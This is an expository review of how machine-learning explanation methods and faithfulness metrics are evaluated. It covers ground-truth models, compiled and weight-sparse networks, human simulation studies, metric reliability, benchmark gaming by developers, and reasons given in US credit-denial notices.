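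A failure on a known network shows that an explanation method can fail, but not how often it fails on trained networks. Matuszek and colleagues therefore warn against using their benchmark to rank methods. They also used a more common kind of layer to build a network that detects molecules containing both a fluorine bond and a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. Integrated gradients did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules, and its average AUROC was 0.708. The score was low partly because integrated gradients started from a blank input of zeros, a poor choice for this network, which also represents oxygen with zeros.

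A method's success on Tracr's networks is also hard to generalise, because it might depend on their unused components being exactly zero. Gupta and colleagues tested whether networks with planted circuits are a better substitute for ordinarily trained ones. For the same 11 tasks, they removed the components that ACDC rejected at various settings from compiled, planted and ordinary networks, then measured the accuracy. In every case, the planted networks' accuracy followed that of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' did. But each planted network does only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition, one of the main obstacles to interpreting language models.

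Like ordinary models, weight-sparse transformers learn their own methods from real code. The mistake on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may count brackets in a similar way, although two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

Gao and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar change to a node that predicts colons had a weaker effect. They picked both features by hand, and the dense model had only four layers.

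Sparse training may not be necessary for every purpose. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and uses those neurons to trace circuits. This approach doesn't require training a special model, but the true circuit is unknown, so researchers still need evidence that the one they found is faithful.

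## Whether people can predict what a model will do

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. Researchers test usefulness by asking people to predict a model's outputs. They can use the same test to compare model classes and to check whether explanations that score well on automatic metrics help people.

### The simulation test

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation (or the model itself) and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong.

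People can predict a model's outputs well without learning anything about the model. If a classifier is right about 90% of film reviews, someone who judges every review correctly and ignores the explanations will match it 90% of the time. The same person will score only 50% if researchers choose reviews so that the classifier is wrong about half of them. Researchers can also have people predict the outputs both before and after they see the explanations, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does. The improvement then shows what the explanations added.

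The test also says little about whether people notice a model's mistakes, or whether they could describe how it works.

### A linear model with its workings shown

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The smaller version of the model had two features:

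$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000$$

The smaller model predicts a price of $840,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet. The larger model kept the terms for bathrooms and square footage and added six more features. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. All participants saw all eight features of each apartment. The two models gave the same rounded price for all but one of the test apartments.

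The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best. The published test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups'. People who saw the eight-feature model's weights did worse than those who saw no weights. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

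Seeing the weights did not help people spot mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the weights should have been able to work this out, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see them. The difference was small, about $37,000 according to the published analysis of variance, but it recurred in the second experiment.

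In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

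Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment, which fits the effect of the warning. They also think that in the first two experiments, people who could not see the weights benefited from guessing wrong about the model. These people seem to have assumed that it would allow for the odd layout and predict a lower price, which may have kept their own estimates down. Being worse at simulating the model may therefore have helped them correct it.

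On ordinary apartments, people followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

The number of features may matter less for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate.

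### Running models by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared three model classes by asking 1,000 people to do the models' calculations themselves. The analysis covered the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. The data were artificial, with two to five unnamed features, so prior knowledge could not help.

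Each person first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for one input. They then predicted the output for a slightly changed input, with no blanks for redoing the calculation. Random guessing would be right half the time on each task.

| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
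| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The neural network had only three units in its hidden layer, but people predicted its output on changed inputs no better than chance. On the first input, their accuracy was not significantly different from that for logistic regression.

The scores for logistic regression are low for a model class considered interpretable. If everyone who could not do the calculation guessed, a score of 64% would mean that only about 27% of people could do it, compared with about 54% for the tree.

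Part of the difficulty came from how the researchers presented the model. Participants had to multiply the features by weights such as −0.26, add up the results and then calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)). The last step was unnecessary, because the answer is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. With a scoring system like the one for sleep apnea, participants would only have had to add a few whole numbers. The experiment therefore compares three ways of displaying a calculation as well as three model classes.

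People took longer when a model needed more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on a neural network. In one of the trees, an input that reached a leaf at depth 5 took 17 operations, and one that reached depth 10 took 32. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for trees, but not for logistic regressions or neural networks. Slack and colleagues did not test any trees or logistic regressions with as many operations as the largest neural networks, so the results cannot show whether those networks were hard because of their form or because of the number of operations they needed.

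Decision trees do not always help people predict a model better than linear weights do. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict how a neural network would classify mushrooms or wines. The explanation was either a small decision tree or a list of linear weights, and both matched the network on 90% of the examples. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. For wines, when people had to remember the explanation, those who had learned the weights were right more often (72.3% against 63.9%). They also succeeded more often at changing one feature of a wine to reverse the network's output (43.6% against 26.8%).

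The mushroom data were less linear, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. Another 300 people failed the comprehension questions and did not take part, so the results come from people who already understood the displays.

### Deletion scores and people's predictions

If automatic scores measured how useful explanations are, people would predict a model's output better from explanations with higher scores. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) tested this on film reviews and on newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism.

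Nguyen first calculated AOPC for a logistic regression, where each word's true contribution is known. On film reviews, the true contributions scored 0.372, LIME scored 0.369 with 5,000 altered copies and 0.317 with 500, and random words scored 0.007. The metric therefore ranked these explanations correctly, although a deletion test suits a linear model particularly well.

The experiment with people used only a neural network. Participants read each text with ten or twenty words highlighted and guessed the network's output, making 15,300 guesses in all.

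| Highlighted words | AOPC, films | People correct, films | AOPC, posts | People correct, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 52.2% | 0.01 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 0.21 | 79.8% | 0.13 | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 0.24 | 85.1% | 0.14 | 76.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.24 | 86.8% | 0.14 | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 0.24 | 85.1% | 0.14 | 79.0% |

AOPC distinguished real explanations from random words, and on film reviews it also distinguished the weaker version of LIME from the rest. It was much less reliable for individual explanations. The next table gives the rank correlation between an explanation's AOPC and the share of people who guessed correctly from that explanation.

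| Network's output | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly positive | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Correctly negative | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Wrongly positive | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Wrongly negative | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The correlations were higher when the network was wrong, probably because people could not then predict its output just by reading the text. When ten random words were highlighted, people relied on their own reading and guessed "positive" for about 65% of positive reviews, whether or not the network had classified them correctly. They therefore matched the network 65.2% of the time when it was right about these reviews and 35.5% of the time when it was wrong.

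Two other things could have weakened the correlations. First, only five people judged each explanation. If each had an 80% chance of being right, the measured share would typically be off by about 18 percentage points, which would hide much of any real relationship. Second, when the network was more confident, AOPC scores were lower but people found its predictions easier to guess. On film reviews, when Nguyen controlled for confidence and type of error, people's accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in AOPC.

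Nguyen also made some explanations worse on purpose, by replacing some of the ten highlighted words in film reviews with random ones.

| Words replaced | AOPC | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.263 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 0.204 | 79.9% |
| 4 | 0.149 | 75.6% |
| 6 | 0.085 | 73.8% |
| 8 | 0.041 | 64.6% |

This is better evidence than the correlations, because the texts and the network stayed the same. It shows that large differences in AOPC can matter to people, at least when the highlighted words have an obvious meaning.

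### Heat maps and team accuracy

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found even weaker correlations for images. In their main study, 320 people saw a photograph, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map. The researchers compared people's accuracy with three scores for the heat maps, including the pointing game.

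The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on photographs of dogs and for a second heat-map method on both sets.

All three scores compare heat maps with hand-drawn boxes, so they measure plausibility, and these results do not show that faithfulness is useless to people. People already knew the network's output, so the task did not test whether they could predict it. The correlations covered only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so they cannot show whether better-scoring heat maps help people catch errors.

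In the main study, people who saw Grad-CAM heat maps reached 72.6% accuracy on everyday photographs. People who saw heat maps from a program that finds the most prominent object, without using the classifier, did almost as well (72.1%). Those who instead saw three similar training images reached 76.1%.

### Setting the correctness of an explanation

Explanations from different methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people graphs of artificial data and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the graph contained an added peak or an added valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made this stretch hard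 to find without help.

A heat map highlighted either the correct stretch of the graph or one shifted to the side, which overlapped the correct one by 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then took a test on 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
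| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy at 70% and 55% was clearly lower than at 100%, and close to the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues suggest that usefulness drops off somewhere between 100% and 70%, instead of declining steadily. If so, a small improvement in a faithfulness score could help people a lot or not at all, depending on the starting score.

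Even with perfect explanations (100% overlap), many of the 51 people stayed near chance. Twenty-three got at least 80% of the test right, but only 12 of those could describe the right pattern. People also judged their own understanding poorly. Of those with the least accurate heat maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect ones.

The study shows that correctness can affect people's predictions. It did not use a trained model or any automatic metric, so it does not show whether a deletion score would have detected the difference.

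### Two readings of a weak correlation

A weak correlation between automatic scores and the accuracy of people's predictions may mean that the metric measures faithfulness poorly. It may also mean that the metric works but faithfulness and usefulness are different properties.

One of Nguyen's newsgroup posts is an example of the second. The network classified a post from the atheism group as Christian, and the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "question". All of them were more common in the Christian group, and deleting a few changed the output. The explanation did well on the deletion test, but most people would not associate these words with Christianity, and they guessed that the network had classified the post as atheist.

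To tell the two readings apart, an experiment needs to measure the same explanations in three ways: how correct they are, how they score and how well people predict from them. It could work as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression, so that the true contributions to the log-odds are known.
2. Make several versions of each explanation by replacing a fixed share of the most important features with others, keeping the length and appearance the same.
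3. Score every version with the metric.
4. Randomly assign people to one version, to random highlights or to no explanation.
5. Ask them to predict the model's output, using equal numbers of cases where the model is right and wrong.

| As explanations become less correct | People's predictions get worse | People's predictions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The metric's scores get worse | The metric is a useful guide | Faithfulness and usefulness differ |
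| The metric's scores stay the same | The metric is poor | The metric is poor, and faithfulness and usefulness differ |

A study could control for prior knowledge by showing half of the participants the real names of the features and the other half only letters. If explanations helped only the first group, their benefit would depend on what people already knew about the subject. Participants should also give their own answer to each case before they predict the model's, so that researchers can tell when they assumed the model agreed with them. The comparisons should account for the model's confidence, since it distorted the correlations for film reviews.

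Baer and colleagues recommend varying the correctness of the model separately from the correctness of the explanation. For example, an explanation of Lipton's basketball classifier that points to the colour orange is right about the model but wrong about basketballs. The AI in Baer and colleagues' own experiment was always right, so an explanation could not be right about the model but wrong about the task.

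None of these studies combined all three measurements. Nguyen had the true contributions and the deletion scores for logistic regression, but tested people only on the neural network. Baer and colleagues had known explanations and people's predictions, but no metric.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models to make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanations. A language model that can classify a film review on its own has the same advantage as a person who knows the subject, so the experiment needs the same controls.

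## What the cases share and where they differ

A model can have known workings and still be too large for anyone to read, while some deep networks have parts that a person can follow. The table shows which of Lipton's three senses of transparency each kind of model meets, where a ground-truth explanation can come from, and which scores can validly be compared.

| Kind of model | Transparency | Ground-truth explanation | Sound comparisons |
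|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Algorithmically transparent; decomposable if the features have clear meanings; simulatable if small | Each feature's contribution to the log-odds, for a stated reference point | Explanations with the same scale and reference point |
| Decision tree | Simulatable if small; decomposable if the features have clear meanings | The path, or the conditions on it that were enough | Which features an explanation selects, but not how much importance it gives them |
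| Additive model | Decomposable if it has few pair terms; simulatable if small | The value of each curve, plus a rule for dividing pair terms | Explanations with the same scale and reference point |
| Tree ensemble | None, unless it has very few small trees | Exact Shapley values, for a stated reference point | Explanations of one ensemble, with a metric that does not repeat one method's own calculation |
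| Ordinary transformer, such as BERT or RoBERTa | Decomposable only within an attention head | None | Explanations of one model that keep the same share of words; with caution, two models after normalisation |
| Self-explaining network | Decomposable only in its final part | None, unless researchers plant an explanation | Explanations from one trained network, under the same allowed changes |
| Compiled or hand-set network | Decomposable for anyone who has the program or rule | The program or rule | Explanations of one network |
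| Weight-sparse transformer | Partly decomposable | None | Circuit sizes for the same tasks at the same level of performance |

Testing a metric requires a known answer but not a readable model. The tree with 64,337 nodes and the hand-set molecule networks both provide a known answer, though neither is readable.

### Comparing explanations and comparing models

Comparing two explanations of one model is safer than comparing two models. Edin and colleagues showed that the lowest and highest possible AOPC scores vary from model to model, and Crothers and colleagues found a similar problem with masking words until the predicted class changes. For one model and one text, the AOPC limits are the same for every explanation, so a higher raw score always means a higher normalised one.

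Averages over several texts can mislead even for one model, because each text has its own limits.

| | Possible scores | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Text 2 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Average AOPC | | 0.275 | 0.310 |
| Average after normalisation | | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Method B has the higher raw average, but method A comes closer to the best possible ranking. Such reversals seem uncommon, since in Edin and colleagues' tests normalisation rarely changed which explanation method came first.

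Explanation scores are comparable only when the other settings match too. Llama's attention weights scored much better when researchers deleted words than when they replaced them, and random scores beat the attention weights when researchers kept more of the text.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* measures how often other inputs that fit an explanation get the same prediction, so its results can also change with the inputs a system receives in use. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser might not need to account for marsupials if the recogniser is used in North America, but it would in Australia.

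### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that a low score may come from a flaw in the explanation or in the model. In one example, a network labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, and LIME highlights the bird's body. With the body blacked out, the network still predicts a bird. A deletion test would count this against LIME, but the network may be making a poor prediction on a strange image.

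The same difficulty affects most other tests.

| Test of an explanation | How a good explanation could fail |
|---|---|
| Delete important features | The model behaves oddly on damaged inputs |
| Add slight noise to the input | The input is close to a decision boundary, so the prediction itself changes |
| Use artificial data with a known formula | The model did not learn the formula |
| Randomise the model's weights | The model still makes meaningful predictions |
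| Ask people to predict the output | People know too little about the task, or the model solves it differently |

Akhavan Rahnama argues that only ground truth from interpretable models avoids the problem, because it comes directly from the model that the method is explaining. If LIME's explanation differs from a logistic regression's true contributions, the error is in LIME's explanation.

This removes one possible cause of a bad score but adds another, the choice of ground truth. On the 20 tabular datasets, SHAP could score badly because it compared each feature with its average while the ground truth compared it with zero. Akhavan Rahnama defends weight times value partly because it differs from one input to the next, but SHAP's values do too. He also objects that deletion gives a feature no importance when its value is average, although weight times value does the same when the value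 is zero. Rescaling the data so that every average is zero makes the two objections identical.

The word "only" is also too strong. The hand-set molecule networks also avoid the problem, although they are not interpretable in the usual sense.

Blaming the model is questionable, because a faithful explanation should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one. If the network recognises a bird without the body, an explanation that presents the body as necessary is wrong. But if it predicts a bird only because of the black patch, the metric is at fault, because it has measured behaviour outside the explanation's intended scope.

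### A robustness metric for good and bad models

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to separate the faults of an explanation method from those of the model without using ground truth. Ordinary sensitivity metrics penalise any change in the explanation, even when a slight change to the input makes the model's output jump and the explanation is right to change. Their metric therefore uses only inputs $\tilde x$ that the model treats similarly:

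$$\text{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|,\qquad |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta$$

$F_y$ is the model's raw score for the predicted class. A lower OSR means a more robust explanation. For each image, a separate network was trained to generate similar images that the model put in the same class.

They then trained two classifiers on each of three image datasets, one fully and the other for only one or two passes through the data. On everyday photographs, for example, the fully trained classifier was 83.9% accurate and the other 56.9%. OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for the good and bad classifiers, but an older sensitivity metric did not. On the photographs, it put integrated gradients last for the good classifier and fourth for the bad one.

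A stable ranking is useful, but it does not show that the explanations are faithful. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method and had the lowest fidelity. Robustness and fidelity can conflict, as in a logistic regression with both weights equal to 2. The inputs (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) have the same log-odds, but their true contributions are (2, 1.6) and (1.6, 2). The correct explanation changes by 0.57 between the two inputs, while a wrong one that gives (1.8, 1.8) for both gets a perfect OSR of zero.

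The control on the output was also loose. The examples use $\delta=5$, and raising one class's raw score by 5 while holding the others constant multiplies its odds by about 148.

### From readable models to deep networks

Researchers who test a metric on a readable model usually want to know whether it works on an opaque one. A failure on the readable model is informative only if the ground truth matches what the metric measures. The tree experiment by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not meet this condition, because its impurity weights do not predict changes in the output.

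A fairer test would use a logistic regression, measure log-odds, and replace deleted features with the reference values that define their true contributions. If a metric still scored some other explanation higher than the true contributions, the metric would be at fault. One such failure would show that the metric doesn't work for every model, but it could still work for transformers.

Passing a test on linear models is weaker evidence about a metric than failing one, because linear models lack the properties that cause most of the problems with these metrics. Deleting a feature changes the log-odds by exactly its contribution, however unrealistic the new input is. The features do not interact, so deleting them one at a time captures their full effect. A metric could pass every test on linear models and still fail on a deep network, where unfamiliar inputs and interactions both matter.

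Some direct evidence of this gap comes from early experiments mentioned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019). The experiments used ground truth from very simple models, and the results were of little use because they did not match those from more complex models and datasets. Akhavan Rahnama also concedes that a method may explain interpretable models accurately but not opaque ones.

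Testing one metric on a series of models whose workings are known would better show its limits. A decision tree includes interactions that a linear model lacks, and a network with hand-set weights adds several layers of calculation. If the metric passes on the linear model but fails on the tree, interactions are a likely cause. Gupta and colleagues found that networks with planted circuits resemble ordinary networks more closely. However, each of these networks performs only one task.

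### Testing metrics without ground truth

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared metrics by what they call diagnosticity. Given a more faithful explanation $u$ and a less faithful one $v$, it is the probability that metric $F$ prefers $u$:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

Nobody knows which explanations of a deep network are faithful, so Chan and colleagues assumed that an explanation from LIME, gradients or a similar method is nearly always more faithful than random scores. They made 8,000 pairs of an explanation and random scores for each combination of classifier and dataset. The table gives averages over three text datasets for BERT and a convolutional network.

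| Metric | BERT (%) | Convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Correlation as words are added in order | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Correlation with single deletions | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1 | 10.5 |

The last metric scores so low because removing one word rarely changes the class. Most pairs therefore tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five extra runs of the model per text.

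However, random scores are easy to detect. A metric could detect them reliably and still be unable to rank LIME against gradients, which is the comparison researchers usually want. The test also favours deletion metrics, because some of the explanations come from methods that delete words.

The main assumption behind diagnosticity may also be wrong, since Basu and Chakraborty found that gradients sometimes did worse than random selections. Chan and colleagues prove that if a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs could be the wrong way round, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the possible error would be larger than the gap in diagnosticity, for BERT, between comprehensiveness and the share of words removed. Chan and colleagues leave tests on linear regression to future work.

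Tomsett and colleagues instead borrowed reliability checks from psychological testing. They applied four explanation methods and an edge detector to one image classifier, and asked whether a metric ranked them in the same order for every image. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector.

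AOPC also gave nearly opposite rankings depending on whether the test removed the most or least relevant pixels first. The edge detector did best when the least relevant pixels were removed first, although it does not use the classifier. It gives low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing these with an average colour removes little information.

Tomsett and colleagues argue that a metric must be reliable to be valid, that is, to measure what it should, but that reliability alone is not enough. But an explanation method could work better for frogs than for ships, and a valid metric would then rank the methods differently for different images. Low agreement between these rankings is still a good reason not to rely on an average score for the next image. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses two of the checks to choose one method for a whole dataset,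 a purpose that suits them better.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, also test reliability because they think validity can't be checked without ground truth. Their framework, MetaQuantus, changes the input or the model's weights. A small change that leaves the predicted class unchanged should barely affect a metric's scores or its ranking of explanation methods. A disruptive change that alters the class should change the scores and make them worse. The overall score is the average across these four requirements, and a perfect score is 1.

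On ImageNet photographs, the ten metrics scored between 0.480 for faithfulness correlation and 0.698 for pixel-flipping, which is closely related to AOPC. After small changes, faithfulness correlation ranked only about a third of the explanation methods the same as before, which is about what randomly reordering the three methods would achieve.

The overall scores are harder to interpret. One of their four parts is a p-value, which averages about 0.5 if small changes move the scores at random with no overall direction, so even a very good metric might reach only about 0.875.

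A deeper problem with the disruptive test is that it is based on the assumption that new explanations computed for the damaged model should score lower, but a good method should explain a damaged model faithfully too. A metric that correctly gives those explanations high scores may therefore do worse on the test. Zafar and colleagues' untrained classifiers raised the same issue.

### Raising scores without better explanations

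Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that a developer can raise deletion scores without changing a model's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. The title refers to the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. Their method adds a second classifier that recognises what kind of text has arrived:

1. If the text is complete, the original model answers as usual.
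2. If the text contains only the explanation's words, the system reports complete confidence in the original class.
3. If those words are missing, it reports no confidence in the original class.

If a model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With the added classifier, the 40% falls to zero and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7. The table gives results for film reviews, where the F1-score stayed at 92.4.

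| Explanation | Original comprehensiveness | With the added classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words with the added classifier beat every real explanation without it. The order of the real methods also reversed.

The new scores are calculated correctly, since the altered system does lose confidence when those words are removed. Two systems can therefore behave identically on every normal review and still have very different scores. The danger of misleading scores is greatest when developers submit both a model and its explanations to a benchmark. An auditor who compares several explanations of a supplied model could also be misled, because Hsia and colleagues trained a separate added classifier for each explanation method, and a developer could train one for only a single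 method.

Using a separate model to grade explanations does not solve the problem. EVAL-X trains a model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the label from the explanation. Hsia and colleagues obtained the best possible scores by encoding the label in the explanation. The graph networks with misleading explanations used commas and full stops in the same way.

### Choices that faithfulness leaves open

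Shanklin and colleagues offer another account of why metrics disagree. They divide a metric into three parts: the altered inputs it compares with the original, its assessment of the model's response to each one, and the way it combines the assessments. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

The distribution $\nu$ supplies comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ evaluates the change in the score $s$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. This form covers eight metrics, including these four.

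| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | Squared error in the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Predicted change and actual change | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected words removed | Fall in the score | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only selected words kept | How well the score holds up | Average |

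Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified, because one cannot check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it is supposed to mean. An explanation that highlights "superb" and "acting" could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first reading and sufficiency tests the second, so the two metrics can give different results without either being wrong.

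They think the eight metrics disagree mainly because the general requirement leaves choices open. Disagreement could also arise because researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness itself, or because they use imperfect methods to estimate a quantity they agree on.

This result is partly due to the choice of metrics, because the framework includes only those that score an explanation by the model's outputs. By that standard, two trees that compute "$x_1$ AND $x_2$" by testing the features in different orders are identical. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must give the path the tree actually takes has a different idea of faithfulness, and no choice of comparisons will settle that disagreement. The framework works best for feature attributions and highlighted words, the scope Shanklin and colleagues give it.

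### Reasons for refusing credit

The main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. It has to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which measure how much each input feature contributes to the gap in log-odds of default between the applicant and an approved reference profile.

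In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |

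A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent inquiries but not credit use. If the credit use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor.

Ranking factors by the last column would select credit history and credit use, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, compared with 5.5 for the two factors that Shapley values select. Correcting missed payments and one of the two interacting factors lowers the log-odds the most, by 7. Like single deletions, this ranking can also miss a problem completely when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty.

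The purpose of the notice does help in choosing a reference profile. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile that would only just qualify. The official guidance gives a similar example, comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Wells Fargo's method allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a much stronger one, set at the 75th percentile of every factor in the favourable direction.

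The law does not specify how to divide joint effects. A lender could defend Shapley values as a fair way to divide the total, but would still have to explain why a fair division matters more than helping applicants find mistakes.

### Different questions or inaccurate answers

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the simpler view that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use. The two accounts imply different outcomes if computation were unlimited. Random error would disappear, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency would still give conflicting results because they measure different things.

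More computation might resolve some of these disagreements but not others. Tomsett and colleagues estimated one metric from 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, so testing more pixels might change the result. More computation would not reconcile the test that removes the most relevant pixels first with the one that removes the least relevant first. The tree experiment, which used impurity weights, mostly fits Shanklin and colleagues' account. Faithfulness correlation's rankings were at chance level after tiny changes, which looks more like unreliability.

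Treating every disagreement as a matter of legitimate choice would also make results easy to manipulate. A lender could try several metrics and report whichever one supported its preferred reasons. Choosing and justifying the metric before seeing any scores would be safer.

### Evaluation cards

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for anyone who introduces a metric. Their review of eleven surveys found that papers often do not state which property a metric measures, or use the same name for different calculations. The card has four parts:

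- The metric's name, the property it measures, and whether the evidence comes from automatic tests, ordinary users or experts at work.
- The models and data it suits, and its assumptions.
- The code, evidence that the metric works, ways to game it, and known failures.
- Its relationship to other metrics, what to do when they disagree, and when not to use it.

The section on gaming would have covered Hsia and colleagues' trick. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that conferences add the card to their existing checklists, starting with workshops. They accept that the card cannot resolve what counts as a good explanation.

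Their sample card describes deletion AUC, the area under the curve of the model's score as important features are removed. According to the card, strange inputs could produce a "high" score by making the model's confidence drop. But a drop shrinks the area, and a smaller area is normally the better result. The form has no field for whether higher or lower is better, and this example shows why it needs one.

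A card for a new metric does not record how later researchers use the metric, so they would need to report the model, the replacement values, the share of features removed and the score for random explanations. A lender that checked its credit notices with such a metric would also have to report the reference profile and explain why it divided joint effects the way it did.
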